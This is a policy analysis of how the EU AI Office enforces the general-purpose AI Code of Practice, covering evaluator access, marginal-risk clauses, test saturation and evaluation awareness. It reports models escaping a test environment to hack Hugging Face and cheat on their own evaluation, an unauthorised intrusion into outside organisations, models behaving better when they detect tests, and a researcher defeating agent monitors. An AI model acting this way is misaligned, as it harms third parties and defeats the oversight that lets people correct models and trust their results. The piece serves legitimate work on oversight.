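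A wider framework also doesn't show that the tests behind it are good. The company can add a manipulation threshold by writing one paragraph, but it then has to find out how much a model can change people's beliefs in realistic conditions. The AI Office has to look for evidence of that work in the Model Report.

### How the general terms get their meaning

The chairs expected the Code to need interpretation. In their statement on the Safety and Security chapter (in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), they asked the AI Office to provide ongoing guidance on how to comply as the technology changes. They also wanted regular reviews and, in very rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect immediately.

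Much of the discussion now takes place in the Signatory Taskforce, which started in February 2026. The AI Office chairs it, and companies that have signed the Code take part. The Taskforce can't change the Code's text or create legal duties, but when the AI Office tells signatories how it interprets "appropriate" or "acceptable", they learn which explanations it is likely to reject.

Its discussions in 2026 have included shared risk forecasts and scenarios for harmful manipulation. Both could make companies' reports easier to compare. If four companies forecast that they will reach a higher risk tier within a year and a fifth forecasts that it will take five years, the AI Office can ask the fifth why its forecast differs. The company might have a good reason, such as a plan to build smaller models.

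A shared manipulation scenario would also limit companies' freedom to choose what they test. Testing whether a model can write one persuasive article tells a company little about how the model might influence someone it talks to every day for a month. If signatories agreed to test the month of conversations, no company could choose only the easier article test. But they might all agree on an easy scenario, leaving the AI Office with nothing better to compare it with.

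At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how companies could use information about released models in their risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Suppose a company's tests suggest that its model refuses nearly all requests for malicious software, but its usage records show that customers regularly get such software by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. The company should correct its risk estimate, even though the model has not changed.

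The AI Office also uses published reports to explain the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, which requires companies to divide up responsibility for systemic risk. It distinguishes four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and providing assurance. For example, a board committee might oversee the risk while the executive in charge of a model owns it. A chief risk officer could support and monitor that executive, and auditors could check whether the arrangement works.

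The report, which ends with a checklist, bases its interpretation on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law, the purpose of the measures and practice in other safety-critical industries. This approach is a good way to fill gaps in the Code because the content doesn't have to come from AI companies. It works better for management than for testing, because other industries have long divided responsibility for risk but have never measured whether a language model could help someone make a weapon.

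Outsiders can criticise a published report, but the Taskforce's members are the companies that have to follow the Code. This arrangement makes sense for practical questions about compliance, but for questions about how much risk the public should bear, it repeats the unequal access that critics complained about during the drafting. The AI Office could correct this by publishing its positions in full and inviting comments before relying on them.

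### When a competitor has already released a dangerous model

The July meeting also dealt with marginal-risk clauses, which let a company proceed with weaker safeguards if a competitor has already released a comparably risky model. These clauses could change the company's release decision when its own framework would otherwise be strictest.

In the framework it published in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

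There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If anyone can already download a model that gives dangerous biological advice, a second company prevents little harm by withholding a similar but better-protected model. Releasing it may even do some good by drawing customers away from the less safe product.

But small additions to the risk can accumulate. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% after one developer releases a model without safeguards. Five other companies then weaken their safeguards one after another, each adding 0.1 percentage points. Each can say that it has barely changed the risk, yet together they have raised it to 1.5%. The first release also made it easier for the other companies to justify weakening their safeguards, although the danger is now greater.

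Anthropic tried to prevent this in 2023 by excluding other companies' language models from its baseline. OpenAI's clause includes those models in the decision but limits how far OpenAI could go by requiring it to stay safer than the competitor. There could still be a long decline in safety if each company needs to be only slightly safer than the worst one.

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the systemic risks stemming from its model are acceptable. The measure makes no exception for what competitors do. Whether this conflicts with a marginal-risk clause depends partly on what "stemming from" means. On one reading, the company must consider all the harm people could do with its model. On a narrower reading, it can subtract the harm they could have done anyway with another company's model.

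The first reading better fits the measure's purpose. A manufacturer of a dangerous medicine would not normally be excused because patients could buy an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could try to include the narrower reading in them and then claim to have followed Measure 4.2.

The AI Office took a position between the two. According to CADE, the Office thinks companies should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This view adds to what the Code's text says. Under it, a company that lowered its safeguards after every competitor's launch would have difficulty calling each launch exceptional.

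The position still leaves the main question open, because the meeting summary doesn't define "exceptional" or "appropriate". A useful rule would require the company to show that it had tested the competitor's model, that its own risk was acceptable without subtracting the competitor's risk, and that it would end the weaker safeguards once the competitor fixed or withdrew its product. The second condition would make the clause almost unnecessary, which may be why companies prefer a less strict one.

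The AI Office can also act against the competitor, which companies could not do when they wrote these clauses. If an unsafe model is on the EU market, restricting it is better than letting everyone else become less careful. This won't work when the developer has published the weights, since people can keep their copies. Even then, the regulator should judge how much the risk has changed, because a company that stands to gain from a lower standard has a conflict of interest.

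### Who counts as an independent evaluator

The Code lets companies choose any external evaluators who are qualified and independent. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on both qualities. It had selected 20 organisations with experience in evaluating models and in AI governance, and experts from 19 of them took part.

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says evaluators should know the subject, have the skills to test for systemic risk and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested clarifying how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office responded to their concerns in a written report but said its views could change as the field develops.

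Financial independence is difficult because somebody has to pay for the work. A testing firm that earns 5% of its income from one developer can afford to lose that customer, but a firm that earns 60% probably can't, and its staff know that a critical report might drive the customer away. A score can reflect this difference better than a simple rule against accepting fees.

The AI Office would have to avoid letting a team's skill make up for a lack of independence. If it scored skill and independence out of ten each and added the scores, a highly skilled team controlled by the developer might get nine for skill and two for independence, beating a competent outside team with five for each. Requiring a minimum score for both would prevent this.

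The choice of participants creates a smaller problem. Experienced evaluators know which qualifications matter, but the AI Office may later apply the criteria to some of the organisations that commented on them. Those organisations have a reason to favour standards they already meet, as AI companies had when they commented on the Code. The criteria could also keep out new testing firms, when providers already complain that there are too few.

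### How much evaluators can see

Even a skilled, independent evaluator can miss a dangerous ability if the company provides only an ordinary version of the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a January 2026 paper by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, proposed three levels of access so that companies, evaluators and officials could describe what an evaluator had received in the same terms.

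At the lowest level, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers but get little information about how it works. At the middle level, they get partial access to its internal workings and substantial information about it. At the highest level, they get full access, including to the weights, and comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues treat time separately, since a team with full access for two days may find less than one with limited access for a month.

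The level of access affects what a test result means. An evaluator at the lowest level may be unable to tell whether a model is refusing to answer or lacks the knowledge, while one with the weights can train away the refusal and ask again. More access also increases the number of people who could leak or steal the model, so the highest level needs strong security. A company should have to explain why a lower level was enough, particularly if it relies on the result to justify releasing the model.

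The AI Office is considering a more ambitious arrangement, in which outside evaluators work within a company for an extended period. It has invited experts to a workshop on these embedded evaluations in January 2027. The evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026. Three days later, Amodei asked for much the same access in his outline of American legislation.

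Embedded evaluators could find problems that no test of a finished model would reveal. They might learn from monitoring records that an internal model had tried to get around its restrictions, or hear from staff that a worrying test result never reached the executives. The Commission's workshop questions cover access to training data, records of internal use, advance notice of new training methods, and whether the evaluators should stay continuously or visit at intervals.

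The most important question in the call is probably what evaluators should be free to publish and on what grounds a company might delay or redact their findings. If a company can remove the one critical finding from a long report without saying so, the public would be better off with no report than with a reassuring one. The AI Office suggests that reports could state what is missing and whether it affects the conclusions.

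Close contact could also weaken evaluators' independence. Someone who has worked beside a company's engineers for two years may come to share their assumptions or hope for a job there. The Commission raises the possibility of rotating individual evaluators and making them wait before taking certain jobs. Both measures are sensible, but each rotation removes someone who knows where to look for problems. Boeing's representatives had the opposite problem, because they were insiders trying to act independently.

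### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order companies to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

The Commission normally reviews documents first, then tests the model, then issues orders. Under Article 91, it can ask for the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If this information is insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code.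 Article 93 then allows it to request changes or restrict the model's availability.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it can take a larger share of a small company's turnover. For a start-up with €100 million in turnover, it would be 15%. The Commission has to consider proportionality, so it could impose a smaller fine.

The Commission may also fine a company for giving misleading information, refusing to provide access or ignoring an order, even if its model is safe. Stan notes that refusing an information request is enough on its own to justify a fine. This matters because the system relies on companies' records, and a company with bad test results might otherwise do better to say nothing.

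According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. These steps give it information that doesn't pass through the provider's management. For example, a customer might report that a model behaves differently from its documentation, or an employee might send in a test result that the company left out.

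### What the Commission has asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, writes that the office had been very cooperative until that date.

Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv what the Commission had asked about (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, whether they act on outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release. It separately questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

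Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every provider because it had been in close contact with some of them. Sparing a company that has already answered is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't assume that a company that received a formal request is doing worse than its competitors, or that one that didn't is doing well.

Some of the later questions concern two incidents from the summer. In July, two OpenAI models used an unknown software flaw to get from their test environment to the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on their own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In the other incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

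Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, who cites a Euronews report. This is the clearest sign so far that the office is willing to reject a company's first account. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked for further information by late November.

| Request | Subjects | What is public |
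|---|---|---|
| First requests, 24 August | Security, external evaluation, monitoring after release | Virkkunen's description, but no official list of recipients |
| Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, reported 14 October | How they contain and test their models | Press reports of the requests and the incidents |
| Further questions to both, reported by 24 November | Number of incidents, effects in the EU, changes in safety practice, and reports that new models are harder to monitor | A Commission spokesperson's summary |

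The Commission has not published the companies' answers. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed description of an escape could help others repeat it. But the Commission could publish its questions, and later a summary of what it accepted or rejected, without revealing the method of attack. Other companies would then learn what the Code requires of them.

Politicians have complained that the Commission reacted too slowly. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament (MEP), said that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Axel Voss, a German MEP, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

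### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

The incidents may be hard to punish because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes from such a test, and lawyers quoted in the press doubt it.

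The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. This definition fits the incident poorly because OpenAI did not intend its models to leave the test environment, although the attack on another company's working systems had real-world effects.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55 itself, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. That duty would lose much of its meaning if everything done during development were exempt. Article 55 also requires providers to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against security threats.

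It may matter whether the models were already on sale, because OpenAI's defence would be stronger for a model that no customer had yet received. Stan identifies one of the two as Sol, OpenAI's flagship model. If customers could use Sol at the time, OpenAI could hardly claim that it was still in the period before release.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code, which covers development and internal use. Signing doesn't extend the Act's scope, so it wouldn't settle the dispute in court. Still, a company would be in an awkward position if it relied on the Code to prove that it manages risks throughout development and then argued that the AI Office had no authority to ask about development.

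OpenAI could also challenge a fine for the July attack as retroactive. It had duties under the Act at the time, but the Commission's power to impose fines began only on 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that a weakness in containment had continued after that date, or that the company had given it misleading answers.

These uncertainties make a quick fine unlikely, but the AI Office can still use the answers to the requests to decide whether to test the models or ask for better containment. A case like this would also show whether the phrase "state of the art" affects in practice how companies keep a model inside a test environment.

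### Can the AI Office check a company's claims?

In November 2026 three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter on AI safety to the leaders of the EU's member states. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, withdrawals and fines where necessary.

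The complaint is largely correct, given how much the Code leaves to the company, but some claims are much easier to check than others.

Computing power is one of the easier figures to check. An official can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the company used, and the length of the training run. With 20,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, 40% utilisation and 90 days of training, the total is about 6 × 10^25 operations. If the company had declared 9 × 10^24, just below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, an official could probably detect the discrepancy from its purchase records and electricity bills.

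Evaluation results are harder to verify because an accurate record can describe a poor test. Suppose a company reports that its model solved 20 of 100 hacking tasks. The AI Office gives the same tasks to an outside team with full access, which gets the model to solve 35. If the two sets of results are independent, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. The office would have good evidence that the company's elicitation was too weak, without relying on the company's opinion of its own method.

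The AI Office can't repeat the companies' tests for every claim. Stan puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, and in September the New York Times reported about 40 in the AI safety unit. If 36 people each work 220 days a year, the unit has 7,920 working days. If ten companies each release two major models a year, and a team of five spends 20 days testing each model for each of the four named risks, the tests would take 8,000 working days. That would leave nobody to read the reports or investigate incidents.

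The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that the office should test a few important claims thoroughly instead of all claims lightly. It could choose some at random so that companies cannot predict which it will check. It should always test a claim when a small error in it would change the release decision, as when a model scores just below a risk tier.

The AI Office has one advantage over every developer in that it can read all the signatories' reports. If four companies retrain their models to remove refusals before a biological test and a fifth uses only a written prompt, the office can tell without an outside researcher that the fifth is behind. The fifth company can't dismiss the better method as impractical when its competitors already use it.

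If all the companies have the same weakness, the comparison would show only best practice, not the state of the art. To find out whether a better method exists, the office needs its scientific adviser, the Scientific Panel, and independent researchers with enough access to try one. The Commission may have to use its own powers to get them that access.

At present, the AI Office can probably recognise a company that tests much worse than its competitors. It is less able to judge the best companies, which have more staff and computing power than it does and may be the only ones to have tried the newest methods. The additional verification requested in the letter would help most with these companies. It would be expensive, but the Commission can appoint outside experts for a particular evaluation, so it doesn't have to employ every specialist it might need.

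## Whether the methods age faster than the rules

The AI Office can find the company that tests worst by comparing companies' reports. But a method can also stop working for every company at once because the models have changed. If the law still treats the old method as good evidence, companies may keep using it, which is how ossification happens. The Code names few methods, so the greater risk under it is that a company keeps an outdated test and nobody outside the company notices.

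### The argument in four steps

The ossification argument is that once a rule names a method and firms invest in meeting it, the method weakens as models change, but the rule takes years to revise.

Suppose a rule exempted any model that failed a certain hacking exam from further cyber tests. Companies would build software to run the exam, and officials would learn to read the results. If attackers connected models to much better tools two years later, a model could fail the exam on its own and still break into networks with those tools. Its developer would still have complied with the rule.

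The steps don't apply equally to every kind of text.

| Step | The Code | Harmonised standards | Statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text names a method | Rarely, since most tests appear only as examples | Likely, because inspectors must be able to reproduce the tests | Not in the AI Act, while in California each company names its own |
| Firms invest in it | Yes | Yes, with a presumption of conformity as the reward | Yes, in whatever they have published |
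| The method weakens | Yes | Certainly for dangerous abilities, less for quality management | Yes |
| Revision is slow | Slow for the text, faster for its interpretation | Yes | Slow for the law, immediate for a company's own framework |

Only standards fit all four steps of the argument, and no harmonised standard covers tests for dangerous abilities. The argument is therefore a strong reason not to write such a standard yet, but a weaker objection to the rules in force.

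The Code leaves the choice of tests open, but it does fix the form of the assessment, with capability tiers and a full review of each model before it goes on the market. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours a different form, in which evaluators periodically assess the whole company instead of each model at release.

One reason to prefer this is that a company's best model may not be for sale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an unreleased "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than the company's Mythos 5. The Code also applies to internal use, but its six-monthly reports cover only a company's most capable models "available on the market". The AI Office can't change that wording through interpretation, so the drafters would have to revise it.

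### Tests that models have outgrown

A test of dangerous abilities reassures a company only if the model fails it. When a model passes almost all of a test, the result gives a lower limit on the model's ability but no upper limit. Evaluators call such a test saturated.

METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, is a good example. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers first estimate how long a human expert would need for each task. They then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. In a simple form, the chance is 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*], where *t* is the time the expert would need and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If *h* is four hours and *k* is 1, the agent's predicted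 success rate is 80% on one-hour tasks and 33% on eight-hour tasks.

The measure needs tasks that the best agents fail, and METR is running out of them. METR had expanded its set of tasks by January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. It gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's time horizon. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower end, a gap equal to nearly 16 months of progress at METR's latest published rate.

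A model would reach Anthropic's 2023 threshold for dangerous autonomy by solving half of a set of tasks that take two to eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 74% of a set of longer tasks from METR, though these differ from Anthropic's. A test designed like Anthropic's would have become outdated in less than three years.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its deployment on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend in earlier models, on information from Anthropic, and on mistakes it had seen, such as misreading subtle instructions. That is a reasonable judgement by experienced people, but another evaluator could disagree after seeing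 the same results.

Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, though with less confidence than before. It had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report, which makes the two ratings harder to compare. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

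If a company follows its original rule strictly, a saturated test makes it too cautious, because every new model reaches the threshold and needs stronger safeguards. The danger comes when the company decides the test no longer means much and relies on its own judgement instead. It may be right about the test, but its interest in selling the model could bias that judgement.

Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, weakened external validity is one of the grounds for updating a Model Report. The company must also apply its safety margin. Suppose a risk tier begins at a time horizon of 40 hours and the company's estimate has the same interval as the one for Opus 4.6. Since 40 hours falls within the interval, the company can't rule out that its model has reached the tier. On a strict reading, it should add the safeguards. The recitals support that reading by invoking the precautionary principle for risks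 that scientific data can't yet fully assess.

The AI Office should easily notice saturation, because near-perfect scores would appear in the Model Report. Saying what the company should do next would be more difficult, because there may be no harder test ready.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. It can make tests of how a model tends to behave less reliable, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. It can also affect capability tests if the model deliberately does badly.

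*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Models were given 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. These models are now old, so the result more likely understates than overstates what current ones can do.

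Models' recognition of tests is a problem if it changes their behaviour, and Schoen and colleagues found that it does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they experimentally varied how aware OpenAI's models were of being tested. The more aware the models were, the fewer covert actions they took.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the cases it takes to be real. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 1% of runs, while users would see it in 5%. Running ten times as many tests would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

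METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) warned that the evaluations might miss some misaligned reasoning in Claude Opus 4. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe", and accepts that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it thinks.

The Code addresses the problem. Its rules against sandbagging cover a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. If a company's test environment has become easy to recognise and a more realistic one exists, the company should switch to it. The company must also tell the AI Office about changes that affect how well safeguards work. One example in the Code is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read.

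Unlike saturation, evaluation awareness is not visible to an official who sees only the score. A model that behaves well only because it recognises the test can get the same score as one that behaves well generally. The company's own researchers, and outside evaluators who can read the model's reasoning or examine its internal workings, are the most likely to notice. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

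### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews are the best public evidence on whether a leading company's methods can support its conclusions. METR helped Anthropic write its first policy, so it has no obvious reason to be hostile to the approach.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and ran no tests of their own for the review, which they described as relatively lightweight.

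Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

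The argument that a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm weakens with every more capable model, and models are saturating the tests that would show when it no longer holds. A company that relies on this argument therefore needs harder tests before each release, or better evidence that its safeguards work.

Earlier reviews had found similar gaps. In March 2026, METR (2026) found several parts of Anthropic's argument about sabotage by Opus 4.6 weak. It relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, which is little evidence about rare disasters and doesn't automatically apply to a stronger model. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research in a catastrophic way, but found that Anthropic's February report didn't provide enough evidence to show this.

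The disagreement became sharper in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time METR had seen a private version of the report and much other confidential data. If a company and a well-informed reviewer interpret a threshold differently, it can't give a clear warning.

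None of this proves that Anthropic's models were dangerous. METR accepted the company's low ratings in the October and November reviews. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting outsiders criticise its reasoning in public. Most developers have given outsiders less material to criticise, so the lack of similar reviews is no reason to think their methods are better.

### Who would notice

The August report also described a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that check for dangerous requests. The company had missed the gap for eleven months. After finding it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models could help with known chemical and biological weapons, although the rating stayed at or below "low".

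An eleven-month gap would span at least one of the six-monthly updates that the Code requires for a company's most capable models. If the company didn't know about the gap, its report would repeat the mistake, and the AI Office would have no reason to question the report unless someone tested the filter independently.

Outside testers can find such faults if they get enough access. METR's June progress report describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents. Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attack almost at once if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. A regulator would have to revisit that conclusion if models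 stopped planning in a form that monitors can read.

Evaluators also need to be able to publish what they find. For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions. Different terms for the November assessment let METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

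Publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the risk that the assessment was meant to measure, so the concern is legitimate. But withholding it leaves readers unable to check the most important evidence. The AI Office is better placed to do so, because companies must give it unredacted Model Reports unless national security law requires redactions. It can also request more information if the decisive evidence is missing.

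The Code gives some protection to evaluators who study a model after its release. A company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days and can't retaliate against them if they follow certain rules. If a university found that a widely used test no longer worked, the company could delay publication of that finding for about six weeks.

### How fast each text can change

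Two years may pass between reviews of the Code. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the ability it measures has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days under METR's older method. At the 131-day rate, the ability would grow about 48-fold in two years, compared with about 21-fold at the older rate.

The table compares the newer figure with the seven-month doubling time that METR originally estimated.

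| Interval | Example | Growth at 131 days | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Update of a Model Report | 2.6-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | Review of a company framework | 7-fold | 3-fold |
| 24 months | Longest expected gap between reviews of the Code | 48-fold | 11-fold |
| 41 months | First AI standard, from request to listing | 740-fold | 58-fold |

Suppose the drafters had written a test into the Code when the best model's time horizon was two hours, and the longest task in the test took eight hours. The horizon would reach eight hours after two doublings, or less than nine months. To stay useful for two years, the test would need tasks that take about 95 hours. If three experts each tried 20 such tasks to establish how long people take, the work would take 5,700 hours, or more than three years for one person working full time.

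Redrafting the text after a review would also take time. If it took nine months, as the original drafting did, 33 months would pass in total and the growth would be about 200-fold.

These figures are extrapolations, and the rate could change in either direction. *METR time horizons*, a post on LessWrong, estimated from the same data that growth was about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Growth between reviews would be 100-fold at the faster rate and ninefold at the slower one.

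The number also measures task length, which is narrower than danger. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale with equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer. A model that completes tasks 48 times as long isn't necessarily 48 times as capable, let alone 48 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of METR's tasks are about software, so the doubling time may be wrong for biology or manipulation. The calculation is still a good guide to how quickly a set of tasks of fixed length becomes too easy, which is enough to show that the Code shouldn't contain such a set.

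AI Office guidance is the fastest public route. The Signatory Taskforce held four meetings in under six months, so the office could discuss a failing test with companies within weeks. Under the Code's recitals, the chapter must be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act, which gives the office's views some weight with signatories. A company could still argue in court that the guidance went beyond the Act or the Code.

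Guidance can state that a particular test no longer counts as state of the art, but it can't create a new duty, such as reporting every six months on models that only a company's staff use.

A standard is harder to correct, because each revision repeats most of the original procedure. If a standard contains a bad test, the Commission could withdraw its listing before a revision is finished, but companies would then have no replacement.

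Legislation isn't always the slowest route. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, slightly less than the drafting of the Code. But it had an urgent deadline, and its most pressing purpose was to postpone duties. Legislators would probably need longer to agree on how to test for biological weapons, and they have less expertise than the people who wrote the Code.

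### What keeps the Code current

The best reply to the argument that binding rules will lock in outdated methods is the Code's requirement that evaluations be at least state of the art. A company that still uses a 2025 test in 2027 can't defend it on the grounds that the drafters considered it good in 2025.

The requirement works well when a better method exists, but it doesn't help when nobody has built one. When METR could not find an upper limit for Mythos 5, the best available method may have been expert judgement, and it is hard to write a good rule for assessing that.

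Someone in government also has to follow the research closely enough to know when a method has become outdated. When the chairs delivered the Code in 2025, they worried that this was "nobody's job" at the AI Office, because its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they proposed a foresight unit with experience of technical work on the most advanced models. They also supported expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people, but it is still well below that size.

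A second reply is that the Code allows alternative means, so the text doesn't lock a company into an old method. But this mainly helps companies that want to change. Companies have more reason to propose a cheaper test than an expensive one that might delay a release, so the AI Office can't rely on them to volunteer the expensive one.

Public methods could reduce this dependence on the companies. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published best practice for third-party evaluators. The network, which began as a group of government AI safety institutes, has ten members, including the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers tests that software can grade, such as multiple-choice questions and longer answers scored against a rubric.

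The document sets out the steps of an evaluation in order. Evaluators should state why they are testing a model, define exactly what they want to measure, and explain why a test measures it. When choosing among existing tests, they should check whether the best models already score near the maximum and whether the questions may have been in the training data. They should then draw out the model's full abilities, recording every change they make. If another AI model grades the answers, they should compare a sample of its grades with human judgements.

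Advice like this goes out of date more slowly than a named test. "Use this set of 200 questions" may be wrong within a year, while "check whether the best models already answer nearly every question correctly" remains useful. Such advice also gives the AI Office a minimum standard that no single company wrote. An evaluator who never checked for saturation would find it hard to claim to have followed good practice.

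However, the document leaves out most of the tests that matter for the most serious risks: attacks on safeguards, agent tasks, expert assessments, tests of how a model tends to behave, and human uplift studies. It refers readers elsewhere for some of them. It also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. The network expects new evaluators to start with automated tests, so they are a sensible first subject. But the document would not have settled METR's disagreements with Anthropic, which were mostly about interpretation.

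The network also warns that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. Similarly, if the only public guidance is about question sets, companies and officials may give those tests too much weight because they are the easiest to defend.

The network's work has only a limited legal role under the Code. When companies identify risks, they must consider relevant information from such initiatives if the AI Office has endorsed them for that purpose, but no similar clause requires companies to follow the network's evaluation methods. The AI Office could still cite the document as evidence of what competent evaluators do. The EU belongs to the network, so it can also help choose the next subject. Agent tasks and behaviour under test would be the most useful subjects.

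### The cost of naming no method

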